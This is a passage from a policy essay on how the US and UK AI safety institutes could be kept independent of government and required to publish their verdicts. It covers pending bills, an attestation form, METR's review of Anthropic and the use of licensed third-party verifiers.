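Two weeks before introducing this bill, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader law, the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than UK AISI's roughly $88 million. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it would license. Fees would protect it somewhat from an angry congressional committee but make it depend more on the industry.

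The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy. This would ease the conflict with Commerce's job of promoting growth, but the Energy Secretary also answers to the President.

The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Most Democrats objected to how broad this "preemption" was, and the sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill. They moved its provisions on the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. By September that bill had gone no further than two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

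### After the midterms

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, expected nothing to pass before then.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Among the competing ideas Hashim and Irwin list, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs want a federal agency that sets standards and an emergency switch for shutting models down. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants the government and independent experts to oversee frontier models constantly. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party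 can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects legislation stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass within months, including compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need, and eleven to override a veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Democrats face stiff opposition from the administration.

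President Trump might well sign a bill that gave CAISI more money, but he is much less likely to sign one that stopped the White House from directing the center, because that would limit his power. A stronger law that required government approval before a model's release could even make the problem worse, because companies and politicians would have far more reason to pressure whoever tested the model.

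### Britain's missing AI bill

British ministers once planned to give the institute a legal basis. In November 2024 Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that an AI bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. No such bill has appeared.

In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic's refusal that month to submit its latest model and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report both support the case for a bill.

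Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

There is a reasonable argument for this order. Most of the developers UK AISI tests are American, and a British law requiring access might lead them to delay releasing models in Britain or lead Washington to threaten tariffs. An agreement among governments would make both less likely.

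But the argument applies only to forcing developers to cooperate. Parliament could protect the institute from ministers without other countries' agreement or new duties on companies. One model is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts. The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of a House of Commons committee. A similar rule for UK AISI would cost little money, but ministers would lose some control, and the institute might find it harder to move staff and information around government.

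### A duty to publish

Neither American bill would have made the June publication halt unlawful. A legal duty to publish would have, and lawmakers could impose one without moving the institute. The duty would have to be specific, because an institute could easily meet a vague one with an uninformative statement.

The duty would need a trigger that ministers don't control, because a minister who feared a bad finding could otherwise tell the institute not to look. The trigger could be the release of any redacted safety document by a very large developer. The FRONTIER Act already has a suitable definition of such developers, which covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The institute would then have, say, 30 days to publish a statement in a fixed form. "We can't draw a conclusion" would be acceptable, as long as the institute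 explained why.

Security agencies would still need to remove some details. Parliament's intelligence committee has a similar arrangement. The Prime Minister can have sensitive material removed from its reports, and the committee marks the gaps with asterisks so readers know where something is missing. But the Prime Minister has no deadline for clearing a report, so publication can be delayed. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019 and cleared it only after the general election that December.

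An official who wants to delete part of an attestation should therefore have to record a reason, and someone with a security clearance outside the chain of command should review the deletion. In the United States the reviewer could be the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the President can't fire. In Britain it could be a senior judge like the one who oversees surveillance warrants. The reviewer needn't have the power to restore the text, because readers would learn a lot from a public note that the reviewer disagreed with a deletion.

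Here is what the institute might publish about the invented virus trial:

> **Statement on the system card for Model X, version 1.2**
>
> *What we examined:* The unredacted card, the trial's raw data and the model. The developer refused our request for its other biological test records.
>
> *Does the redacted passage match the developer's description?* Yes.
>
> *Did the developer have good reason to redact it?* In part. One sentence names laboratory steps and should stay secret. The developer could safely publish the other, which gives the success counts.
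>
> *Does the evidence support the conclusion that the model gives novices no meaningful help?* No. The trial was too small to rule out substantial help.
>
> *Deletions from this statement:* One sentence, at a security agency's request. The outside reviewer read it and agreed.
>
> *Instructions:* Nobody outside the institute asked us to change our findings. The developer checked this statement for trade secrets and requested no changes.
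>
> *Signed by the director and the lead tester.*

The last entry is more useful than it looks, because Britain's civil service rules prevent lying much better than they prevent silence. If the form is compulsory, officials could keep quiet about an instruction only by signing a false statement, which they have a right to refuse to do.

The form would take staff time, and CAISI is already short of staff. It might also make developers less willing to share records voluntarily, though any refusal would now appear in the statement. Publication has some Republican support, as the June letter from Sen. Ted Budd's office showed. UK AISI could adopt the form immediately, without legislation, if ministers agreed. A voluntary version would be weaker, but people would notice if the institute later stopped using it.

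### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to attestation than either government has. Anthropic gave it access to internal data, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

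Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and METR told its readers so. In a separate review that month, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

METR answered the question readers care about most, whether the evidence supports the company's claim, and its answer was unwelcome. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. There is no public evidence that METR's review prompted the announcement.

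METR's criticism of Anthropic is credible partly because METR risked its future access to the company by making it, and because no minister could have stopped it. But Anthropic decided what METR saw and which passages the public could read. METR could disclose how much was missing, but readers had no second opinion on whether publishing the missing evidence would have helped competitors. A government institute could have provided one by reading the same material.

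The two kinds of attester have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to want both. Return to the reader who is 70% confident that some withheld evidence is adequate. A politically pressured institute vouches for 95% of adequate cases and 60% of inadequate ones. Suppose a private evaluator that worries about keeping its access vouches for 95% and 30%, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

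| Government institute | Private evaluator | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches | Hasn't looked | 79% |
| Vouches | Vouches | 92% |
| Vouches | Refuses | 21% |

The last row is the useful one. Without the private evaluator, the reader would have stayed at 79% about evidence that is probably bad.

A second government's institute can serve the same purpose. CAISI and UK AISI could each promise to publish a verdict on the same American model on the same day, without seeing the other's first. Their joint report on Kimi K3 shows that they can work together, though readers of a joint report can't see disagreements that separate reports would show. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, but wouldn't require it to. The Trump administration asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. It has since dropped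 the request, but the episode shows how easily one government can prevent the other's institute from giving a verdict.

### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed private reviewer, called an "independent verification organization", with access to unredacted materials at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and the public would get a redacted version of the report.

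State attorneys general could also request the audit reports. This may be the bill's best protection against a cover-up, because most attorneys general are elected, and they come from both parties and don't answer to the President.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also discourage verifiers from being too lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this kind of verification, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods. OpenAI backed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

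Political pressure could still affect licensing, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would grant and revoke the licences. The bill limits the Under Secretary's discretion by listing the findings that justify revocation, but one of them, that a verifier's methods have become obsolete, is open to argument. The bill's standard is also partly a political judgment, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Attesters can defend their work more easily if they only have to say whether the evidence supports a claim.

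Developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers. The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks put the true share at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.

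The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, and industry fees would pay for the work. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that Congress needs such a body because recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies. Their plan, which has not been adopted, would stop developers from picking lenient auditors. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked the system might stay out, and whoever ran the clearinghouse would face the same pressures as the head of CAISI.

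### What distance from government would cost

Many people who work with these institutes would say that being close to government helps them. Officials show classified intelligence to colleagues, ministers read reports from people they know, and companies share more with testers who can help them deal with the rest of government. On this view, an institute that moves further from government keeps its reputation but learns less.

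UK AISI is the best evidence for this objection. Transformer says it has more influence inside government than CAISI because it has links with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its leaders have ties to Number 10 and GCHQ. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what UK AISI does.

Clearances are the easiest part to address, because governments also grant them to people outside ministries. The testers who read Huawei's source code held clearances while employed by Huawei. An earlier Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would have a private organisation run a laboratory for a government department, a long-established arrangement also used for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Such a laboratory could pay far more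 than the civil service, where pay caps are about half of what AI companies often pay new PhD graduates. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a large one to a software institute with a budget of about $130 million.

Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department would sponsor this one and choose its broad goals, which include promoting American exports. The laboratory would put some distance between the testers and the Commerce Secretary, but the department would still decide whether to renew its contract.

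The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep CAISI in NIST but give its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would address much of the complaint that nobody consults the centre, without making its staff answer to White House advisers.

Developers' cooperation is harder to secure. A company will sometimes open its records to outsiders with no state power, as Anthropic did for METR, but Anthropic kept control of what the public saw. A developer may tell a discreet government office things it wouldn't tell an institute that has to publish. UK AISI offers some reassurance, because it has published plenty of unflattering results and still has access to many models.

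The objection is therefore strong against moving the testers out of government but fairly weak against making them publish. UK AISI could keep its clearances, colleagues and access to the Prime Minister even if it had to issue a one-page statement within 30 days.

### What the reforms would have changed in 2026

| Event | Reform most likely to have prevented it | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns loses the CAISI job after four days (April) | Fixed term, with dismissal only for cause | Uncertain. Officials could still have asked Burns to resign, and the courts might not uphold the protection |
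| CAISI halts publication (June) | Duty to publish | Very likely, for any statement the duty covered |
| Commerce takes Fable offline (June) | The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders | Uncertain. Commerce could still have acted fast |
| The public hears CAISI's view of Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic (June) | Duty to publish | Likely, though perhaps weeks later |
| Ministers move UK AISI to a new department in a day (July) | A separate legal body | Likely, though ministers could still change which department oversees it |
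| Anthropic declines to give UK AISI its latest model (September) | British legal powers to demand access | Fairly likely, if the company wanted to sell the model in Britain |
| The White House plans to take over three CAISI officials (October) | A statute that keeps the centre in NIST | Unlikely, because officials can move without the centre |

The Fable case is the least clear. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one would need a written finding that the developer could challenge in court. But Commerce used export controls in June, and the bill might not stop it from using them if it argued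 that it was protecting national security more generally.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the only one of these reforms to have passed a committee, but it probably would not have prevented any of the seven.
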